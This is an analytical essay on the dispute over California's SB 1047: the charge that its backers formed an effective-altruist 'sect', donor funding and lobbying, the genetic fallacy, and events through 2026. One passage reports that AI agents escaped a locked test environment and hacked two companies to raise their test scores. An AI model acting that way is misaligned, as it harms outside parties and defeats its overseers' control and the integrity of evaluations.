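Ball ends by comparing Sacramento with the US Senate. Starting in autumn 2023, the Senate held a series of "Insight Forums" with more than 150 speakers, including Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who fears AI could cause human extinction, and Andrew Ng, who does not. In May 2024 the Senate's working group on AI largely advised against rushing into onerous rules for models. Ball concludes that senators became calmer because they heard from both sides, while Sacramento, an "ideological monoculture", heard from only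 one.

### How well the argument holds up

Ball's essay includes name-calling, but much of it can be checked. The claim about drafting came from an earlier Pirate Wires article by Brandon Gorrell, which quotes Nathan Calvin of the center's lobbying arm. Calvin said that his group gave technical advice but that Wiener and his staff "made the final call" on everything in the bill. Fortune (2024) reported in November that Hendrycks had played "a big role in drafting" it. Even Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, imagined that the center had provided "some much-needed technical expertise". The dispute is therefore over how much of the bill was Wiener's, not whether the center helped with the text.

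According to Calvin, Wiener published a statement of intent to legislate in mid-2023 and then asked the center and the other sponsors to help him flesh it out. On this account, Wiener already wanted a bill when he approached them, which is awkward for Ball's argument. Ball could reply that Wiener had absorbed the idea from his friends in the housing movement, but Ball gives no evidence that Wiener and those friends ever discussed AI. Grants for housing campaigns show only that the two sides knew and liked each other's work. Ball's essay also leaves out the other two sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which fit less neatly into the picture of a single sect behind the bill.

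The claim that legislators heard only from those who turned up is stronger for the bill's first few months. Y Combinator did not publish its letter against the bill until June, after the Senate had passed it almost unanimously. By July the opposition was loud. Wiener told Goldman that he had accepted some of the amendments the industry's lobbyists suggested, but Ng, who had spoken to Wiener, felt the changes did not respond to the industry's concerns.

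Ball also offers a competing explanation, that California wanted to regulate technology for everyone. He spends about a quarter of his essay on this ambition, and notes that a European Union official praised SB 1047 and two other California bills for covering most of what the EU's AI Act covers. A CalMatters report carried by KQED found that EU officials had advised the legislature behind the scenes. A legislature eager to regulate AI and encouraged by Brussels might have passed a similar bill whoever helped draft it.

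### Brian Chau's version

In the same month, the libertarian magazine Reason published *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, a shorter attack by Brian Chau, who also writes the newsletter From the New World. Chau wrote that a "doomsday prediction" drove the AI safety movement, which had "hundreds of millions of dollars behind it" and heavy backing from billionaires such as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. He said lawmakers had fallen for the center's "one-sided narratives" while mainstream experts got on with their work. He added that politicians of different parties had since caught up with the evidence and that California was out of step.

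Chau was ruder in his newsletter, From the New World. In *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, written after the August amendments, he blamed the bill on "unscientific Doomer billionaires who believe, verbatim, in 'human extinction'". The phrasing is odd, because the donors want to prevent extinction, and "believe in" makes it sound like an article of faith, or even a hope. Garry Tan's remark about "EA things" has a similar effect, but Chau at least says what he thinks the belief is and who pays to spread it.

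In a later post in From the New World, Chau calls effective altruists "foreigners in their own country" who have learned to speak like the natives. He says that as opposition grew, they stopped presenting SB 1047 as a way to slow AI research and began describing it as a bill about bioterrorism. He quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, as saying that many people at other organisations privately agreed with it but gave the public a "watered-down version".

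If that is true of the bill's sponsors, we can infer little about why they wanted it from its lack of apocalyptic language. But the quotation names no organisation, and Chau's argument is very hard to refute, because he can call the bill's mention of biological weapons a disguise and could have taken any mention of extinction as proof. The only way to test the argument is to ask whether the provisions make sense for someone who worries about weapons and cyberattacks but not about extinction.

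### Who the critics worked for

Lawfare introduced Ball as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University when he discussed the veto on its podcast. He later advised the White House on AI and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, according to the foundation's *Dean Ball* (2026). Staff at that think tank had both defended and criticised the safety groups in Politico.

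Mike Solana, who founded Pirate Wires, is a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Mike Solana*. The encyclopedia article *Pirate Wires* says that Founders Fund and the investor Peter Thiel funded the newsletter from which the magazine grew. Solana maintains that the magazine is fully independent, and Pirate Wires asked readers in its launch statement to support it with subscriptions.

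Chau had the most direct interest. He was executive director of the Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". Its chairman runs an AI start-up, and its board includes Guillaume Verdon, who heads an AI hardware company and founded effective accelerationism, a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Alliance for the Future's *About Us* lists these people but no donors. Transformer's *Alliance for the Future director Brian Chau has history of racist, sexist remarks* reports that the group was campaigning against SB 1047 and made false claims in the campaign, such as that the bill could jail developers "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Most of the article concerns remarks unrelated to the bill.

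Tan's firm, Y Combinator, invests in start-ups and gathered signatures against the bill from more than a hundred of them. These ties mean that people with money in AI were paying for some of the complaints about billionaires, though that doesn't make the arguments wrong. In the Alliance's case, they did so with less disclosure than Open Philanthropy, which publishes its grants.

### The people and the text

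All three pieces spend more space on the politics around the bill than on its contents. Roughly two of the 24 paragraphs in Ball's essay explain what the bill would do, and about ten discuss effective altruists and their influence. Most of the rest cover the opposition, Congress and the ambitions of the California legislature. Chau's 14-paragraph piece for Reason describes the requirements in one sentence ("extensive safety protocols" and "harsh liabilities"). A few paragraphs quote experts on the damage they say the bill would do, and three are about the movement and its donors.

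Of these pieces, Chau's angry newsletter has the largest share of comment on the bill's text, about a third, though its two main points are shaky. He says the amendments spared researchers from arrest for publishing open models, but the criminal penalty that legislators removed was for perjury, or lying to the state. He also says the Frontier Model Division survived, renamed the "Board of Frontier Models". The official digests describe a bigger change, with most of the oversight passing to the Attorney General.

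Ball's Pirate Wires article was about the people behind the bill, but he had been analysing the bill itself in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, since February 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited that work as an influence on his own view.

Ball changed his mind about that part. The day after the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he called the safety movement "a long-term friend" of anyone who wants technology to improve the world, and praised it for being pro-science and wary of state control. He still thought its model of intelligence "often hopelessly naïve", but he suggested breaking SB 1047 into pieces and looking for agreement on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency.

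He went further in December, writing in Hyperdimensional (2024), "I viewed AI safety as an enemy," and calling this a mistake that had helped make the argument over SB 1047 needlessly partisan. In May, three months before the Pirate Wires essay, he had already described his opponents as "honest and good faith people", but he admitted that this attitude had taken a while to reach all of his writing. By the end of the summer he had made friends in the movement, including Daniel Kokotajlo, with whom he wrote an article proposing transparency rules as a compromise.

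Ball did not change his mind about the bill, and he still thought the safety community was "structurally power-seeking", a phrase he borrowed from his friend Richard Ngo. But he now thought a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which has nothing to do with extinction, was a better example of the state overreach he feared. When Wiener returned with SB 53, a narrower bill that would make AI companies report on safety, Ball called it a "victory for reasonable voices", according to TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. This history is good evidence that his case against SB 1047 did not depend on the claim that its backers were a sect.

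### How common the language was

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has complained of the opposite problem. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she wrote that journalists rarely mentioned Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, the movement's biggest funders. News reports about SB 1047 provide a small test of her claim.

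The comparison below uses eight of them from 2024. They are Goldman's article; a CalMatters report on KQED's site; an Associated Press story by Nguyễn (2024), *California is eyeing legislation that would make AI firms ensure their systems*; GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI "catastrophe"*; a Semafor article by Quach (2024), *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein*; a piece in The Nation (2024); a Fortune (2024) explainer from 26 August; and Fortune's report a day later on Elon Musk's endorsement. The sample is hand-picked and includes three articles from one magazine, so it can't show how the press as a whole covered the bill.

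| Report | How it describes the people involved | What it explains about the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Quach, 5 June | Hendrycks is "one of the chief backers" and also advises Musk's xAI | Its purpose as insurance in case Trump reversed federal efforts |
| Nguyễn, 2 July | Supporters include "some of the most renowned AI researchers"; no funders | Cost threshold, safety tests, a new state agency, lawsuits |
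| Goldman, 15 July | "Doomers", in quotation marks; names Open Philanthropy and Tallinn as funders | Cost threshold, tests, audits, the ban on risky releases |
| GZERO Media, summer | Supporters are "prominent academics"; no funders | Critical harms, cost threshold, the shutdown requirement |
| The Nation, 15 August | Anthropic is the "most safety-oriented top AI company" | Enforcement before a disaster compared with liability after one |
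| Fortune, 26 August | Anthropic "markets itself as safety focused" | Yearly audits, incident reports, fines |
| Fortune, 27 August | Quotes Musk, a long-standing advocate of AI regulation by his own account | How it compares with Biden's executive order |
| KQED, September | Pause.ai, which endorsed the bill, is "a proponent of regulating AI" | Testing rules, and how it compares with the year's other AI bills |

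Nguyễn, Goldman and GZERO each cover the whole dispute, but only Goldman names the sponsors' funders or uses the word "doomers". Weiss-Blatt's complaint is therefore a fair criticism of the other two, whose readers would learn which companies opposed the bill but not who funded one of its sponsors. They would still learn much more about the bill than Reason's readers did.

Reporters could also convey strong criticism of the bill's priorities without calling anyone a believer. KQED's report raises the possibility that the most worrying harms are "commonplace rather than apocalyptic", a view it attributes to Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research institute. She thought lawmakers had paid too much attention to existential risk and would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations.

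The same report is relevant to the charge that SB 1047 diverted attention from present harms. Nearly 100 companies opposed AB 2930, a bill against algorithmic discrimination, and its author withdrew it that year after a Senate committee narrowed it to employment. Several bills on deepfakes passed. Industry opposition seems a more likely cause of AB 2930's failure than a lack of time, though SB 1047 certainly got more attention.

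### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The harshest version of the sect charge is older than SB 1047. At the end of 2023, Techdirt published Weiss-Blatt's article *2023* under the joke heading "from the ai-doomerism-was-funded-by-a-cult dept". She calculated that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014, and that Open Philanthropy provided more than 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds. She also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, a former admirer of effective altruism, who said that it had become "cultish". He objected mostly to its priorities, because he thought the money would have saved more lives if spent on malaria.

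Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks brought this research to the White House's side of the argument in November 2025, citing Weiss-Blatt's work in a post that blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. Weiss-Blatt's map of the movement shows hundreds of groups, from university laboratories to blogs, with much of the money coming from a few donors. She concludes that it is "a top down" movement rather than a grassroots one. Adelstein, who defends effective altruism, told Roytburg that many of the groups on the map used similar language without coordinating, and that most people's fears about AI concerned cheating, bias and jobs.

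Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, supports Adelstein on the second point. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that, in this research, the public ranked existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI. Seismic has an incentive to say that the public needs more persuading. Still, if donors had manufactured Americans' distrust, existential risk should rank higher, because that is the fear they paid to spread.

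The Inquirer ran a Washington Post report that attributed the phrase "doomer industrial complex" to Sacks. A technology newsletter soon summarised the same report under the headline *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, without quotation marks around the phrase, as though such a complex plainly existed.

Estimates of the money grew too. Roytburg gave Weiss-Blatt's total as more than $1 billion. In May 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, put effective altruist spending at $5.9 billion over six years, but its count included left-of-centre political causes and other grants and lobbying. The figures measure different things, so the increase is weak evidence of how fast spending on AI safety rose.

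The Bull Moose figure appears in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), about Humans First, a group led by Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who helped organise the rally of 6 January 2021. More than 60 of Trump's supporters, including Steve Bannon, had signed the group's letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before release. That is stricter than SB 1047, which left the decision to release a model with its developer. The Examiner traced Humans First to a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy, and quoted the publisher Jordan Schachtel, who called the group a new "wrapper" on an old product.

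Kremer replied that the group had separated from the center before she joined and had taken no money from Moskovitz. She did not dispute the Examiner's account of the group's origin. But that origin can't explain why Bannon and the others signed, and Kremer said she had joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. Schachtel's publication, The Dossier, extended the charge to journalists. Its *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* accused the Tarbell Center, which gives grants for reporting on AI, of paying for coverage that treats the technology as a "slow-motion apocalypse".

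William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, gave the charge a philosophical basis in a 2026 essay for Compact. He argues that effective altruism treats a stranger's claims on us as equal to our own child's, and so dissolves loyalty to family and nation. He says that six grant-makers aligned with the movement gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, and expects far more once Anthropic's founders, who have pledged 80% of their wealth, can sell their shares. He calls Yudkowsky the most influential of the "doomsayers" and also cites the Zizians, a violent cult that he links to six killings. The Zizians broke away from the same Bay Area scene, so their conduct is poor evidence about the people they left.

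Thibeau wants Congress to make grant-makers disclose their networks, and to make AI companies with federal contracts reveal the values they train into their models and accept government audits. In the fight over SB 1047, Ball and Chau used the movement's beliefs to argue against regulating AI developers, whereas Thibeau uses them to argue for it.

### The 2026 campaigns

The charge also reached the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), formed in August 2025 to support "pro-AI" candidates. The Washington Post's *Funding battle to influence US politicians and voters over AI* (2025) reported that its backers wanted to quash the debate over whether AI might overpower humanity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by April 2026, industry-backed super PACs were calling the safety community "doomers" and accusing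 it of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who blamed "doomer" rhetoric for a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home.

The complaint about disclosure had more substance by then than in 2024. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safety rules, had more than $50 million and that its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million. The law does not require it to name the others. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* noted that Leading the Future discloses all its donors, who include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but also funds a separate group that almost certainly has undisclosed donors.

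Safety groups also use the word "billionaire". Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with support from tech workers, says it is fighting attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. In July it had nearly $400,000 in hand, while Leading the Future had roughly $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

It is unclear whether Wiener's opponents made this charge in his own run for Congress. The Inquirer's account of the attacks on "doomers" does not mention his race, though it would seem an obvious place for the charge, since Ball had linked Wiener's ambitions to the bill two years earlier.

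## The defence: that the comparison with a sect says nothing about the bill

Ball made friends in the AI safety movement and continued to oppose SB 1047. Some of the bill's defenders thought someone could equally reject the movement's predictions and still want the law.

### What the defenders argued

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just returned from two years at OpenAI, gave the clearest statement of this view in *In Support of SB 1047*, a blog post he wrote while the bill was waiting for Newsom's decision. He thought the bill did "remarkably little", and presumed that a company whose carelessness led to a disaster could already be sued. He wrote that nobody needed to be a "Yudkowskyan doomer" to support the bill. Someone who expected an AI to improve itself suddenly and take over would find it nearly useless, "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". He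 thought it would help most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond, as they had with earlier technologies.

A common suspicion on the left is that technology companies spread talk of extinction to hype their products and put off regulation of present harms. The journalist Garrison Lovely answered it in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024), a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin that appeared a month before the bill. Lovely looked at who had signed a 2023 statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the nearly 700 signatories were academics. None worked for Amazon, Apple or IBM, and no Meta executive had signed. Only one signatory, Moskovitz, ran a publicly traded company, which is awkward for anyone defending the movement against the funding charge. The heads of OpenAI and other leading AI laboratories had also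 signed, so Lovely's count shows that the industry was divided, not that it was uninterested.

Lovely disclosed his own ties to effective altruism. He had given 10 to 20 percent of his income to charity after discovering the movement, volunteered as a local organiser, and once received a grant from a fund that Open Philanthropy supports.

After the veto, Scott Alexander wrote an account of the campaign on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on anonymous sources who had supported the bill. Alexander is a leading figure among the rationalists, a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings and overlaps with EA. He thought the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta refuted the charge that the bill was a plot by big AI companies. He also thought the fight proved that "AI doomers are willing to stand up to Big Tech", contrary to the claims of socialists who took people like him for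 stooges of the industry.

Others directed the accusation about billionaires at the AI industry. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* blamed the veto on Ron Conway, a Democratic donor with stakes in several AI companies, and on a16z, which had hired a confidant of Newsom's as a lobbyist. The Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* replied to Politico's February 2024 article on safety lobbyists. The magazine, which is wary of new technology and does not claim to be balanced, said that the real "cult of AI" was Big Tech's. It also objected to the label "doomsayers" and to the article's omission of the industry's far larger lobbying budgets.

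The Technoskeptic was right about the missing budgets, although Bordelon covered the industry's lobbyists in other articles. It was wrong to find a contradiction in the charge that the donors wanted regulation and wanted to escape it, because a company can want rules that cost its smaller rivals more than they cost it.

### The argument in four steps

Most of these replies meet one accusation with another. They leave open how the comparison with a sect was supposed to count against the bill in the first place. Neither Ball nor Chau wrote out the steps from a strange movement to a bad law, but the argument would have to go roughly like this:

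1. The bill's backers expect an AI catastrophe.
2. They hold this belief as a creed, not on evidence.
3. The bill follows from the creed.
4. So lawmakers and voters should discount the bill.

### Did the backers expect a catastrophe?

Some of the bill's supporters did fear that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety published the 2023 statement on extinction, and Alexander describes SB 1047 as a way to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes". Ball could show only that Wiener and the effective altruists had been allies on housing, but Alexander gives evidence about where the bill came from. He writes that a former girlfriend of his explained AI risk to a state senator, who was still thinking hard about it months later, and that this is part of the story behind SB 1047. He also cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons"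 in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future.

Other groups backed the bill for different reasons. Economic Security California Action wanted a public computing cluster, CalCompute, so that academics could train models without asking venture capitalists for money. According to Alexander, someone made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety groups' in a single bill. To him, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA seemed mainly worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, though people in show business showed more interest in existential risk in a later open letter. Ball observed that some of the actors who backed the bill dismissed the idea of catastrophe altogether.

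Public support was wider still. Alexander reports a poll, whose wording both sides had agreed on, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. Lovely wrote in The Guardian that both Republicans and Democrats consistently say in national polls that they worry about AI and favour regulating it.

"Expect" is also too strong a word for many who do worry about extinction. Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of the machine learning researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. A person who puts the risk at 10% expects things to turn out well but may still want precautions.

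### Creed or evidence

The charge that the belief is a creed has some support. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Bordelon reported that Yudkowsky would accept even war between nuclear powers to stop a malignant AI, which suggests extreme confidence in a forecast. A researcher told Bordelon that Washington had skipped the studies of whether there is any risk at all. Raji was angry about a study of AI and bioweapons by Open Philanthropy-funded researchers because, she said, anyone could find the same information with Google.

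But the belief rests on an argument whose steps other people can dispute. In Lovely's summary, an AI that matched human scientists could be copied a vast number of times to do AI research, and each generation could design a more capable one. A system that became powerful enough this way might harm people without malice, because they stood in the way of its goals. Three sceptics, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, the complexity researcher Melanie Mitchell and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, told Lovely that they had seen no convincing evidence that AI systems were becoming more autonomous. This is an ordinary disagreement about facts, and readers could look for such evidence themselves.

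In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The agents showed the kind of autonomy that the sceptics had not yet seen when they spoke to Lovely, though cheating on a test is a long way from destroying humanity.

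Another sign of a creed would be a refusal to change one's mind, and here the record is mixed. At seventeen, Yudkowsky published a manifesto that called for a digital superintelligence to solve humanity's problems. Over the next decade he came to fear superintelligence, and in 2008 he wrote about the change. Lovely calls this a "conversion story", and a critic could use the same phrase with a different meaning. The word "conversion" doesn't show whether he changed his mind for good reasons, which is what matters.

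Politico's other points of resemblance were prophets, group houses and a mission to save the world. The group houses are real. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno Religion* (2025), a New York Times article, describes rationalist houses in New York and Boston, and traces the first international EA summit, in 2013, to an Oakland house where the staff of a start-up called Leverage Research lived and worked. People who depend on one group for both work and housing may find it hard to disagree with that group, which is a reason to worry about Leverage. But as far as the published reporting shows, none of SB 1047's sponsors ran such a house.

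Converts, prophecy and mission are common in politics. Abolitionists and temperance campaigners had all of them, and opponents of nuclear weapons have warned of the end of civilisation since the 1940s. The bill's opponents had them too. Marc Andreessen, whose firm led the campaign against it, published a manifesto in 2023 that listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress and called preventable deaths caused by slowing AI "a form of murder". Lovely finds "cultish scientism" in effective accelerationism, the movement that Verdon founded and Andreessen promotes. At the 2022 holiday party of OpenAI, which also opposed the bill, the chief scientist led a chant of "Feel the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people at almost any intellectual task. If such things discredited a position on SB 1047, they would discredit both support for the bill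 and opposition to it.

### The warnings of 2026

The picture of a small sect became much harder to maintain on 28 July 2026, when employees of competing AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

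The letter asked the United States government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Its signatories were particularly concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They didn't ask for a pause, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the ones he had spoken to didn't want one. Altman, who had usually argued for moving faster, said after the Hugging Face breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". OpenAI agreed in a company statement, which the blogger Zvi quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

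Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on deep learning, had been making a stronger claim since 2023, when they were the lead signatories of the statement on extinction. In September 2026 a group including Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki also issued a public warning.

This agreement matters partly because the signatories of the July letter have reasons to play the danger down. They earn their living by building the technology, and their employers compete fiercely. Sacks's theory that Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" bought the alarm, which Fortune reported in 2025, might explain some public opinion, but it poorly explains why Meta's chief scientist would sign. Hinton and Bengio are harder still to explain as products of a Bay Area subculture, since both had spent decades on deep learning before they began to warn about it in public.

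But agreement among the signatories doesn't prove that they are right, since a large group can also share a belief on faith, as churches do. The signatories are also less independent than their number suggests. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who helped get the company started, and Altman has said Yudkowsky was "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI. Some of the signatories may therefore have learned to worry from the same few writers, and then chosen employers who shared the worry. The count also leaves out everyone who read the letter and decided not to sign. And a person can sign a request for tools to slow AI down without thinking that extinction is likely.

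The timing is also a problem, because the claim that the backers held a creed is about their reasons in 2024, when they had seen much less than the signatories had by 2026. People can believe something on poor grounds and turn out to be right. The later warnings are good evidence that experts can fear losing control of AI, but weaker evidence that each of the bill's backers had good reasons for that fear.

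### When a bill's origin matters

Even if the backers did hold a creed, the comparison would discredit the bill only if the bill depended on that creed. Aaronson's remark about tissue paper counts against such a dependence. So does Transformer's point that OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised the White House and other governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and the bill would have made this testing compulsory.

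The last step, discounting the bill because of its backers' beliefs, is open to a standard objection in logic. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of fallacies, defines the fallacy as drawing a conclusion about a claim solely from its origin. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, traces the modern form of the objection to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who in 1938 distinguished how someone came to a belief (the context of discovery) from what supports it (the context of justification). Whether an annual audit of a company's safety procedures catches mistakes does not depend on why someone first proposed it.

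Where a claim comes from sometimes matters, though, as Yudkowsky himself has argued. In Read the Sequences' *The Genetic Fallacy*, he says we would trust a chess move from the computer Deep Blue because we know how the program chooses moves, even though we can't check all its calculations. The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument, since a liar's testimony deserves little credit but a liar's argument may still be valid.

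The case for SB 1047 had both kinds of support. A legislator could judge the whistleblower clause by reading it, but she had to rely on experts to tell her how likely a future model was to help someone make a biological weapon. It was therefore reasonable to ask how those experts had formed their views, who paid them and whether they all came from the same circle. Aaronson thought the liability rules required less trust, because anyone who considered AI harmless should expect them never to apply. One of his readers replied that companies would have to write safety plans in advance, and bear the cost, even if AI proved harmless.

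A bill's origin also matters when its backers decide what reaches the agenda, which is the concern behind the diversion charge. Readers can't tell from a bill's text which other bills were never written, and the backers' beliefs help explain why the one they worked on concerned mass casualties.

Aaronson said that only one version of the opponents' argument made sense to him. They might see the bill as a stalking horse, expecting that once people who fear catastrophe have a say in policy, they will ask for more until they have killed the industry. He replied that this reasoning would rule out any regulation of AI. His reply is a little too hasty, because supporters' aims are some guide to what they will ask for next. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was narrower, but he wrote it after a defeat, and a victory might have encouraged the movement to go further.

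The defenders did not always argue on the bill's merits either. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) argued that the industry opposed the bill to avoid liability and gave other reasons because it could not admit this. Aaronson ended his post by noting that the opponents "all coincidentally have strong financial stakes in being left unregulated". Those stakes are a good reason to doubt an investor's prediction that start-ups will flee California, but they have no bearing on an objection that another reader, Nick Moran, raised under the same post. Moran thought the bill made developers answer for modified versions of their models that they had no means of testing, and so in effect banned the release of powerful open models. Aaronson replied that a company should share the blame if it published a model that strangers could easily turn into a tool for starting a pandemic.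 They could argue about the bill without mentioning each other's funding or beliefs about the end of the world.

### The best case for the likeness to religion

Isaac Barnes May, a scholar of religion and a fellow at Yale Law School's Information Society Project, has made the comparison more carefully than the bill's opponents did. His October 2025 essay in Canopy Forum, *AI Regulation and the Risk of Ideological Capture*, does not discuss SB 1047. It starts from *Malnak v. Yogi*, a 1979 case about Transcendental Meditation in which a judge proposed three questions for deciding whether a belief system is legally a religion: whether it deals with ultimate concerns, whether it is comprehensive, and whether it has outward signs such as rituals or clergy.

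May answers yes to the first two questions for effective altruism and rationalism. He writes that their followers have views on the fate of humanity, and often on whether reality is a computer simulation, and that they share a set of canonical books. He admits that a yes is hardest to justify on the question about outward signs, but points to the pledge to give away 10% of one's income, the same share as a tithe, and to recruitment among university students.

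Much of this evidence is irrelevant to a dispute about AI safety, where nobody's argument depends on the simulation theory. A test this loose might also count Marxism as a religion, since it has a canon and a theory of history. And a court that accepted May's answers would have decided how the constitution treats the movement, not whether AI is dangerous.

His political argument is stronger. He borrows the idea of public reason from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens should justify laws to one another with reasons they can all share. Officials have long listened to religious groups on these terms. During the Cold War they heard proposals from Quakers, knowing that they were pacifists. May thinks this kind of knowledge is missing from debates about AI. When Kokotajlo appeared on a New York Times podcast to describe how AI might cause human extinction, the programme introduced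 him as an AI researcher and did not mention his involvement with effective altruism. May does not want such people ignored, but he fears a "religious regulatory capture", in which the experts who cite one another, run the conferences and advise the policymakers all belong to one community, and outsiders mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

This danger is real, and it would exist even if the community were a school of economists. It is also not confined to one side. May describes lectures in 2025 in which Thiel, who had once funded Yudkowsky's institute, suggested that the Antichrist would be someone like Yudkowsky or Greta Thunberg, and presented limits on AI as opposed to Christianity.

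May's remedy is to keep the believers involved, but alongside other people. The debate in Sacramento met that condition by the summer of 2024, but hardly did in the bill's first few months.

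## Whether the donors' money shaped the policy or served their interests

Paid lobbyists make it easier to be heard in a legislature, and by the summer of 2024 both sides of the fight over SB 1047 were paying them. The complaints about Open Philanthropy and its allies combine three questions: how much they spent, whether the public could find out, and whether the bill would have made them richer. A donor can spend heavily and openly without profiting, so the answer to one question tells us little about the other two.

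### Open Philanthropy's grants

Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy by the time Wiener turned to it. This fits the two general-support grants the center had received by mid-2023, of $5,160,000 and $4,025,729. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* also lists $1,433,000 for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes, and $1,866,559 awarded in October 2023. The four grants total about $12.5 million.

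The October payment is some evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy was pushing the bill through the center. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* describes it as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of running costs. Funders usually make such grants when they stop funding a recipient, to give it time to find other money. Good Ventures did not explain the decision. The center's main funder therefore seems to have been ending its support four months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, although its money was probably still covering the center's costs while the Assembly debated the bill. Open Philanthropy did know that it was supporting advocacy. In November 2022 it described the center's work as technical research and "field-building", and its description in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* included "advocacy".

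None of the four grants went to the Action Fund, the center's legally separate lobbying arm. According to Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax filings, the Action Fund took in $3.6 million in 2024, five times as much as in 2023, and spent $2.4 million. It had four employees, and Hendrycks was its unpaid president. It paid outside lobbyists about $501,000 and lawyers about $477,000. These amounts cover all its work that year, in both Washington and Sacramento.

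Weiss-Blatt calculated that Open Philanthropy provided more than 90% of the center's funds, which is at the top of the plausible range. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a compilation of tax data, attributes $9.2 million of $13.0 million in recorded grants to Good Ventures, or 71%. Another $2.5 million came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from other donors. If all of that $2.5 million came from Moskovitz and Tuna, their share would be 90%.

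The first group of Washington fellows cost $2,869,940. According to Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, this paid for individual fellows, some of their host organisations and part of the cost of running the programme. Adding Good Ventures' $11.8 million for Horizon in 2023, the grants to RAND and CSET that Politico reported, and the four grants to the center brings the total to about $140 million between 2019 and 2023. This is the figure that best supports the critics. But it includes $10 million for biosecurity and any CSET work on subjects other than AI, and it paid mainly for research and staff, which lobbying totals leave out.

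### The opponents' lobbying

Google reported spending $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, nearly 90 times as much as in the same months of 2023. CalMatters (2024) reported that $9.75 million of this went to two groups that ran advertisements against a pair of bills requiring large platforms to pay for news, so the total should not be compared with the Action Fund's half a million. Google listed more than 30 bills in its filing without saying how much it spent on each, so the remaining sum of just under $1 million can't be divided among them. Wiener said that Google's campaign against SB 1047 was "not a tidal wave of activity" and took place mostly online.

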